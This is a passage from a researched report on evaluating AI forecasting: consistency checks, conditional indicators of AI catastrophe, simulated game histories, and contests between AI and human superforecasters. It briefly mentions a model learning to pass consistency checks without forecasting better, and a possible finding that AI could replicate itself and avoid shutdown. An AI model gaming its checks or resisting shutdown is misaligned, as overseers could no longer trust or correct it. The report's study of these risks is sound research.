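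The checks apply to questions of any horizon. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. OpenForecaster's developers used this test to see whether training on outcomes had also improved the model's longer-range forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports in its detailed results that the average sure profit fell by 15% after training, although its main text says 44%. On a second measure, which allows for the random error of a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulation, violations fell by only 4%.

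The improvement was uneven. The sure profit fell by 75% on a check for two events both happening, but rose by 46% on the negation check. On the conditional checks, which had been the best guides to accuracy, it fell by 15% for one conditional and 3% for two in a row. The second measure barely changed for either. This is modest evidence that training on questions that resolve soon makes longer-range forecasts more consistent, but it does not show that they are more accurate. When the questions resolve, researchers will be able to check whether the more consistent models also forecast better several years ahead.

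### Consistent but wrong

A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. For instance, giving 50% to an event and 50% to its negation is consistent, even if the event's true chance is 1%. The forecaster fails the two conditional checks and a check on the chance that at least one of two events happens. The conditional check, for example, requires 50% × 50% = 25% for both events happening, but the forecaster says 50%. On the news questions, these three checks also had the highest correlations between the sure profit and the Brier score, so they may deserve the most weight.

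A model could pass all ten checks and still forecast badly. One model could give an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 30% chance and another could give it 0.1%, and if each answered every related question to match, no one could make a sure profit by betting against either. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest having a second model search for checks that the first will fail. This would make it harder for the first model to pass without improving its forecasts, but it would not show which of two consistent models is right.

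Consistency checks are more informative when they connect a long-term question to one that resolves soon. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of war in each of the next 25 years, assuming peace until then, but only a 10% chance over the whole period. The yearly figures imply about 40%, so developers can tell today that at least one of the answers is wrong. Outcomes from similar questions could then test the first-year figure, but not the later ones.

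## Early indicators, conditional questions and simulated histories

Nobody will know for decades whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, but some warning signs could appear within a few years. Forecasters can link the two with a conditional question, in which they estimate how likely one event is if another happens. For example, they might estimate how likely a catastrophe by 2100 is if an AI system causes a serious accident by 2030.

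### What an indicator is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5% and gives an early indicator a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, the forecaster will raise the risk to 15%, and if it does not, they will lower it to 2.5%. These numbers are coherent, because the average of the two later forecasts equals today's:

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 3% + 2% = 5%.

The value of information is the amount a forecaster expects to learn from an answer. One way to measure it is the expected improvement in the Brier score. Today the forecaster expects a score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the catastrophe question. After 2030 they expect

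0.2 × (0.15 × 0.85) + 0.8 × (0.025 × 0.975) = 0.0450.

The indicator improves the score by 0.0025. Knowing the answer in advance would improve it by 0.0475, so the indicator provides about 5% of the maximum improvement. Under the log score, which is more sensitive near zero, it provides about 10%.

An indicator that would sharply change a forecast can still add very little if it is unlikely to occur. For example, if an event would raise the risk from 5% to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected improvement in the Brier score is about 0.0002.

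When the indicator resolves in 2030, the forecaster receives a score for the 20% but not for the 15% or the 2.5%. A second forecaster might also say 5% and 20% but think the indicator would frighten governments into acting, and so put the risk at 4% if the indicator appears and 5.25% if it does not. Both forecasters get the same score on the indicator. If it appears, one will put the risk at 15% and the other at 4%, and nothing that happens in 2030 will show who is right.

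Forecasters can test only one of the two conditional probabilities linking the indicator to the outcome, because the indicator either appears or does not. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between conditions that people can observe and counterfactual ones that they cannot. If the indicator does not appear, forecasters cannot check the 15% even once they know the outcome in 2100.

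### Looking for good indicators

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find informative indicators systematically. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, described in *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though sometimes only if an earlier event had happened. The resulting branching chains of events are the conditional trees.

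The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with exact criteria. One question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems restrict people's lives in any of several ways, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters gave a probability for each question and said how each answer would change their forecast of extinction.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. Among those resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, whether AI would cause large-scale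 deaths and meet an ineffectual response, had 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the platforms do not choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The eight forecasters also worked very quickly. More importantly, the value of information measures how far people expect to change their minds, and a forecaster with a mistaken idea of how catastrophes begin can find an irrelevant question highly informative. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their views as they expected. That would test whether people can predict their own reactions, but not whether the questions are linked to extinction. The most informative question is also less useful in practice, because many people will have died by the time it resolves yes.

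### Two groups that hardly moved

Indicators can also help explain why people disagree. After its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found large differences between experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a project in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views the most in expectation. Most of these questions resolve by 2030.

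The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

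The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Both groups could also summarise the other side's arguments well.

For at least half the people in each group, the best crux was worth at least 5% to 10% of the maximum value of information. The institute illustrates this with two hypothetical participants, shown here with the earlier example. The last two columns give the indicator's value as a share of the maximum.

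| Forecaster | Risk now | Chance of the indicator | Risk if it appears | Risk if it does not | Value, Brier score | Value, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 5% | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5% | 5% |
| Sceptical participant | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 1% | 9% |

The two groups' best cruxes mostly differed. The concerned group's were about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly seek power. One of the strongest cruxes for both was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

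Two coherent forecasters can expect a crux to narrow the gap between them only if they also disagree about how likely the indicator is. If they give it the same chance of appearing, each one's average forecast after learning whether it appeared equals their present forecast, so neither can expect the gap to shrink. As the institute points out, people who could expect one question to bring them much closer together would already disagree less.

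Their disagreement was largely about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being.

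Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, when the two groups' short-range accuracy can be compared. The institute leaves open how much weight the more accurate group's forecast for 2100 should then get. The same limit applies to a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters assumed various test results and forecast the effects of faster AI research. The tests can produce those results soon, but they cannot show whether the forecasters drew the right conclusions from them.

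### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the US economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A bad economy in 2026 could help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027. The answer could therefore be yes even if the Democrats do no harm.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad at the time of the election, and who wins makes no difference to it.

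| Economy at the election | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |

The chance of a bad economy a year later is 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. A well-calibrated forecaster would give these probabilities, but a voter who read the 20-point difference as the effect of electing Democrats would be completely wrong.

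Forecasters should use the conditional probability for a warning sign, because a worrying test result can be a good reason to expect trouble even though the test does not cause it. Evaluating a policy requires its causal effect. A government might restrict AI only after a serious scare, so the risk could be higher in the worlds with restrictions even if the restrictions reduce it. The forecasters who ranked COVID-19 policies using reciprocal scoring were estimating causal effects.

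One remedy is to hold the common causes fixed. In the table, once the forecaster knows the state of the economy at the election, the winner makes no difference. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI could do this for many causes at once. Ten yes/no causes produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for a model. At least one company already tries something similar, although nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on listing the right causes, since omitting an important one can still distort the answer.

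### How well AI answers conditional questions

The evidence from real events is thin. According to Alexander, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they did not entirely understand conditions. Alexander's account is second-hand and gives no figures. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new test.

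People nevertheless already use such forecasts. The companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer them, and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes some too. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The models also forecast the highest score any AI system will reach by March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42. An increase of that size would raise the dashboard's main estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

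The score will be known in March 2027, but the factor will be almost impossible to check. Telling 0.47% from 0.67% would take about 19,000 independent questions, by the earlier formula for comparing two forecasters.

### Replaying a simulated history

Researchers can rerun a one-off history only in a simulation. IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournaments, built a research programme on this idea. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that people often draw lessons from counterfactual forecasts, such as the claim that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. Researchers cannot confirm such claims from real history. IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, a summary of the programme, describes how hundreds of people instead predicted outcomes in complex simulations, but it gives no results. According to *ForecastBench-Sim*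 (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), the 2017 plan was for forecasters to read reports of Civilization games played by computer.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute now test language models in a similar way with Freeciv, a free version of Civilization. Five computer-controlled civilisations play for 60 turns. Software then saves the game and writes a report on their cities, technologies, treasuries and wars. The model reads the report and forecasts later events, such as whether one civilisation will capture a city from another.

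A saved game can illustrate the difference between conditional and causal questions. Suppose researchers replay the game 1,000 times from turn 60, with different random events each time. Two civilisations go to war in 200 replays, and one of them loses three cities in 60 of those, so its probability of losing three cities, given war, is 30%. To find the effect of the war, the researchers would edit the saved game so that the two civilisations are at war, change nothing else, and replay the game.

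*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes an early version of the benchmark that tried two such edits, changing a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models made forecasts with and without being told about the edit. On average, every model's forecasts were closer to what happened in the edited game when it was told. But this was a small demonstration, and the researchers continued each game only once, so luck affected the results. In a separate check on the republic questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360 when told about the real change, which is worse than always answering 50%. Its score was 0.165 when the added condition was meaningless. The model was clearly reacting to the content of the condition, but not necessarily in a sensible way.

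The November version replays each saved game 1,000 times, which is enough to measure a 1% chance to within about 0.3 percentage points. One question is therefore enough to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 1% from one who says 3%, whereas in the real world it takes about 400 questions. Rarer events need more replays, but these can run quickly. In Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity, ten game years take about a ninth of a second. At that speed, one processor core could run 100,000 replays in about three hours, enough to measure a 0.1% chance to within about a tenth of its value.

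### What the replays found

The November study tested 24 models on two games, Freeciv and Micropolis, and on Starsim, an epidemic simulator. For the games, the baseline in the table is how often the event happened in other simulated worlds. For Starsim, it is a forecast that ignores the vaccination campaign.

| Simulator | Questions | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | 983 with a true probability between 5% and 95% | 17 of 24 |
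| Micropolis | 940 on rarer events | 16 of 24 |
| Freeciv | 750 with a true probability between 5% and 95% | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv | 300 on rarer events | 9 of 24 |
| Freeciv | 400 conditional questions | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim | 24 on the effect of vaccination | 23 of 23 |

For the conditional questions, Lee and colleagues told the models one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that their revised forecasts were, on average, no closer to the truth than the originals. The same problem could affect anyone who uses early indicators, because it is much easier to see that a bad sign should raise the risk than to know whether the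 risk should go from 5% to 6% or to 15%.

The models did better on questions about vaccines. They were told in one added sentence that a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21, and they forecast the number of new infections. All 23 models with complete answers beat the baseline. This is an easier causal question than most because epidemiologists have standard equations for it. Without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models were more accurate than those equations, which used only the information in the report.

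The models also appeared to greatly overestimate rare events. In Freeciv, the rare events had an average true probability of 2%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. In Micropolis, the true average was 1.5%, and the average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Even an ideal forecaster would show part of this gap. Suppose two civilisations look the same in the report, but one has a 1% chance of collapse and the other 9%, because of details found only in the saved game. The best possible forecast for both is 5%, which looks too high if researchers keep only the case with the 1% chance.

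That effect is unlikely to explain all of the gap in Freeciv, where the base rates beat most models on rare events and all of them on questions with closer to even odds. The base rates did well because other games provide a good reference class, which the models did not see. Lee and colleagues also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may understate what the models can do.

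### From games to the world

Simulated worlds also let researchers score long-range forecasts without a long wait. In the November study, the average error on Freeciv quantities, such as the number of cities, more than doubled when the forecast horizon increased from 30 turns to 150. The models underestimated how much could change over the longer horizon. The true value exceeded their 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with at most 25% for a calibrated forecaster.

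Lee and colleagues found the same mistake in real data when they asked models to forecast measles cases in US states for seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks, the true number exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time. This is useful evidence that a simulation can reveal a weakness that also affects real forecasts, although it covers only one kind of mistake and one disease.

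The evidence on general forecasting skill is weaker. Models that did well in the simulations also tended to do well on two of three leaderboards based on real events, but more capable models tend to do better on all such tests. After adjusting for general capability, Lee and colleagues could not rule out that no relationship remained.

They also suggest training models on simulations. Rewarding a model for matching how often an outcome occurs across replays would avoid the noise of single outcomes, much as past frequencies did for the model that forecast football games. Simulations would provide an almost unlimited supply of new questions. Nobody has yet tested whether a model trained this way would forecast real events better.

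One reason for doubt is that the models' training data probably includes text about these games. Another is that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas real governments learn and adapt. Alexander suggests that the game may still show how much harder conditional and causal questions are than ordinary ones, even if every kind is harder in the real world. That is plausible for wars and elections, which have some counterpart in the game, but less so for an unprecedented catastrophe, because Micropolis can produce only the disasters its programmers included.

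## Contests between AI and human forecasters on live questions

In a live contest, people and AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so later information cannot leak to them as it can in a backtest. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the forecasting platform Metaculus compares automated forecasting bots with its best human forecasters. The leading AI systems had roughly caught up with the human forecasters in both by the summer of 2026. This result is well supported for questions that resolve within a few months, but the contests tested questions that take longer to resolve and very improbable events much less.

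### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes how it works, based on its public code and data. Each round has 500 yes/no questions. Software writes half of them, called dataset questions, from templates and databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Entrants see each market question with the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due.

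The 39 superforecasters answered questions in only one round, in July 2024, while AI systems answer new questions in every round. Scores on different questions are not directly comparable, so the institute adjusts them for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's score, so a forecaster who matches that price gets an adjusted score of zero and one who beats it gets a negative score.

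By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, and converts the total to the Brier index, the 0-to-100 scale that Murphy used:

100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from the scores of the systems that answered them. The overall score is the plain average of the two halves.

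### Level with the superforecasters

In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead of every model. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, cited two guesses about when AI would catch up. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two.

Nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce a final answer.

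Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. A slightly weaker system could easily get values like these, so they do not prove equality. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

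On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about new, one-off events, while doing well on dataset questions depends on looking up large amounts of data and calculating base rates.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which ten professionals, chosen for their track records, answer some of the same questions as the bots. In the spring 2026 season there were 99 such questions. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for ten of the best bots, usually by taking the median. If a yes/no question resolves yes, the bots' head-to-head score is

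100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

For example, if the professionals said 80% and the bots said 65.5%, the bots would score −20. These are the average scores for each season with a professional team. They come from Metaculus, except for the latest season's, which comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
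|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals typically assigned the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did. A year later the difference was less than 1%, although the interval is consistent with a true advantage of up to about 6% for either side.

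The best individual forecasters are still mostly people. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually in the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The bot and professional teams reached similar averages in different ways. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

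Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter, including bots. An AI won it for the first time in summer 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On 20 August, shortly before the Cup ended, a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports these standings but compares them to "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head contests, despite working with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters.

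De Neufville thinks the bots' main advantage is that they can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Fast research helps a lot when the answer depends on facts already available, but probably less when the causes of an event lie decades in the future.

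### Human forecasts from 2024

The most prominent critic of the ForecastBench result is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses and so has a commercial interest in the dispute. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the institute's announcement, objects that constantly improving AI systems are being compared with human performance from two years earlier. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project's experiments had found that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the average at about eight superforecasters per question, compared with at least 16 in the company's own work.

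These are fair criticisms, and the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. But the difficulty adjustment seems to treat the superforecasters fairly. Dominus found that entrants tend to do better relative to the market on some kinds of question than on others, which could have favoured one side. Allowing for the mix of questions the superforecasters received changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

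The published index can still mislead anyone who compares scores from different dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average market question had become harder. Cassi's 76.6 in August was better than the superforecasters' score on the same date, even though it was below their 80.3 from April.

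The Metaculus tournaments best answer the objection about old forecasts, because the professionals there forecast in the same week as the bots. The professionals can also see one another's forecasts and discuss each question, yet the bots have caught up. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in those tournaments as evidence for its view, but the two 2026 seasons no longer support that view. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results by early December.

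### Weather, sport and share prices

Another complaint, from Good Judgment, is that decision-makers rarely need help with many of the questions ForecastBench asks. Half of the score comes from dataset questions, and Good Judgment points out that some of the market questions resemble them. The institute's own examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that decision-makers instead ask about new political situations and emerging risks, for which data are scarce.

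The institute does report the two halves separately, and Cassi's system did well on both. But the market score also mixes political events with sport and climate records, so it cannot show how well the system forecasts political events alone.

FutureEval has a similar mixture. Its spring questions included whether the US government would be treating the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was), how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and what petrol would cost in April. The bots' head-to-head score was +3.47 on numerical questions and −2.51 on yes/no questions, which is consistent with AI doing relatively better where there are long data series. However, Metaculus warns against reading much into this because the samples were small (27 numerical questions and 63 yes/no questions).

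Neither organisation's account of its 2026 results gives the share of questions about new political events. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from datasets, which cover armed conflicts only through monthly counts, so the share there cannot be much more than half and is probably much less.

### Many entries and a little luck

With enough entrants, some will do well by chance. ForecastBench had tested 527 entries on at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. If all of them had been exactly as good as the market, about 13 would still have appeared significantly better than it on a test with a 2.5% false positive rate.

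Early leads can also disappear. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment notes that three of the four had dropped below the superforecasters by mid-April. To guard against this, the institute waits 50 days before it adds a system to the main table. The wait gives more questions time to resolve, but it doesn't correct for the number of systems being compared.

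Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the Cup is more exposed to luck because it has only about fifty questions. Placings can also look better than they are. In the Spring 2026 Cup, a bot that runs a general-purpose Claude model on a fixed prompt came 33rd among 1,130 people. But most people had skipped many questions, and Metaculus calculates that the bot was 33rd of 54 among those who answered more than three-quarters of them.

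FutureEval largely avoids this problem. In the spring, Metaculus chose the team's ten bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, then compared the bot team with the professionals only on questions both had answered. A bot chosen because of luck would be no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second set. The near-tie with the professionals is therefore better evidence of skill than first place in a Cup or on a leaderboard with hundreds of entries.

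### Do the systems beat the market price?

Entrants who see a market price can score well just by copying it. ForecastBench's organisers found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast matched the market price exactly.

Dominus used the benchmark's data to estimate how much seeing the market price helps a model's forecasts. The institute runs its baseline models with and without the price. Without it, the models had a typical Brier index of 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. With it, they reached 68.1. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their own reasoning made the forecasts worse. These are basic models without the search tools of the leading systems, but three-quarters of all leaderboard entries also scored no better than they would have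 by copying the price.

Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries separately. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The calculation uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price that entrants were given. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so an entrant could improve on the price it was given and still score worse than the market in this test.

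Two forecasters came close to passing. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220, with a p-value of 0.004 before correction, and the superforecasters had −0.0173, with a p-value of 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it scored well on many of the same questions.

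A high score does not show whether a system reasons independently or starts from the market price and adjusts it. People also start from the price, as when one superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions, in a backtest starting from November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts.

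Some people can still improve on market prices for political events, at least slightly. On the eve of the November 2026 US Senate elections, Good Judgment's superforecasters and Polymarket both had forecasts for 16 races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat would win a close race in Alaska. If the Democrat lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. This is a small sample, since the two favoured different candidates in only one race and all 16 races depended on a shared national mood. Good Judgment also has an interest in the result.

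Reliance on prices is a serious limitation for slow and one-off questions, because many of them have no market and prices on distant events are unreliable. A system that is excellent at improving a good price by one or two points may be much less useful when no good price exists. The baseline models' scores without the price suggest that the drop in performance could be large, although nobody has published the same comparison for Cassi's system.

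### How far ahead the contests look

ForecastBench's questions have horizons from a week to ten years, but only a fraction have resolved, and Good Judgment notes that most of those had short horizons. The leading entry is labelled Cassi-2026-05-10, and if that is the date of its first forecasts, the questions behind the July announcement had horizons of at most about ten weeks.

The Metaculus contests are also short. In the spring season of FutureEval, forecasters answered questions between January and mid-April 2026, and all the events resolved by the end of May. The autumn Cup runs from 28 August to 1 January (Metaculus, 2026).

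| Contest | Time from forecast to resolution |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench, the July 2026 result for Cassi | about ten weeks at most |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | less than five months |
| Metaculus Cup, autumn 2026 | about four months at most |

Parity between AI and human forecasters over these periods is weak evidence that they would be equally accurate over 25 years. Alexander considers AI equal or superior to top human forecasters on traditional questions, but writes that researchers still need to learn how this success decays on other kinds of questions. ForecastBench will provide part of the answer, because some of the forecasts it has already collected resolve years from now. The systems that made them will be out of date by then, but researchers will be able to see how quickly each system's advantage shrank as the horizon grew.

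### Equal scores and rare events

Forecasters with equal average scores may not be equally well calibrated, especially on rare events, because the averages depend mostly on events that could plausibly have gone either way.

Suppose one question in ten concerns an event with a true probability of 0.1%, and an AI system gives each of these events 3% but matches the superforecasters on all other questions. Its expected Brier score is worse by (0.03 − 0.001)² = 0.00084 on those questions and by 0.000084 overall. The margin of error on Cassi's market score is about 0.017, some 200 times as large. Metaculus's head-to-head score is more sensitive to errors near zero, and the same mistake would lower the system's score there by 0.26 points on average. That happens to equal the bots' entire deficit in summer 2026, but it is well within the margin of error of about 6 points. A system could therefore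 overestimate the probability of rare catastrophes thirtyfold and be statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters in both contests.

A calibration curve, which plots how often events happened against the probabilities forecasters gave them, would show more than an average does. Neither the institute's July announcement nor Metaculus's spring analysis includes one, and neither gives separate results for events with probabilities below 5%.

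The closest thing to such a result is a comparison by Dominus, who sorted the ForecastBench market questions by how far the price was from 50%. Half of them had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Relative to the market, the average entrant did worse on these than on questions priced near 50%, by 0.035 on the Brier score. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013. A forecaster who matched the market on questions priced near 50% but gave about 13% to events with a 2% chance would show a difference of about this size. A few confident mistakes could also produce it, so the figure does not establish that the strongest systems overestimate improbable events. It does suggest that even they have more trouble with questions priced near 0% or 100%.

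Contest rules may encourage bots to avoid extreme probabilities. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots adjust their initial probabilities and cap extreme ones, which is sensible in a tournament with a log score. But a bot that never goes below 2% gives the same forecast for a 2% risk and a 0.01% risk.

Human forecasters have not passed a strict test of this kind either. Good Judgment praises its superforecasters for staying at 100% before the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 93%, their Brier score on that question was 0.005 better than the market's. But if each such meeting had a 7% chance of a surprise, ten in a row would still pass without one about half the time. A run of successes at 100% is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters can tell a 7% risk from a negligible one.

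Much larger samples exist for crowds and markets. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that has learned to stay close to crowd forecasts would probably share that bias. A contest that measures difficulty by the market's error would not penalise the system for this until enough events in those areas had resolved.

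## Long-range forecasts by people, checked decades later

Old human forecasts can extend the record from months to decades, but very few gave a probability for a clearly defined event. The most useful set is the one Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997. It contains evidence of real skill 25 years ahead in forecasting nuclear proliferation, but of much less skill in forecasting changes to national borders.

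### Two topics, three horizons

In 1988, 13 people forecast which states would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also forecast 40 possible border changes, such as a secession in Sudan or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. They gave each event a probability for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and most finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the topic. Four people counted as proliferation experts in 1988. In 1997, 11 counted as proliferation experts and nine as border experts. The others were highly educated generalists.

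By 2022, three of the suspected states had tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border changes had happened. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate column shows the score from giving every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic | Horizon | Events that happened | Base rate | Experts | Non-experts |
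|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
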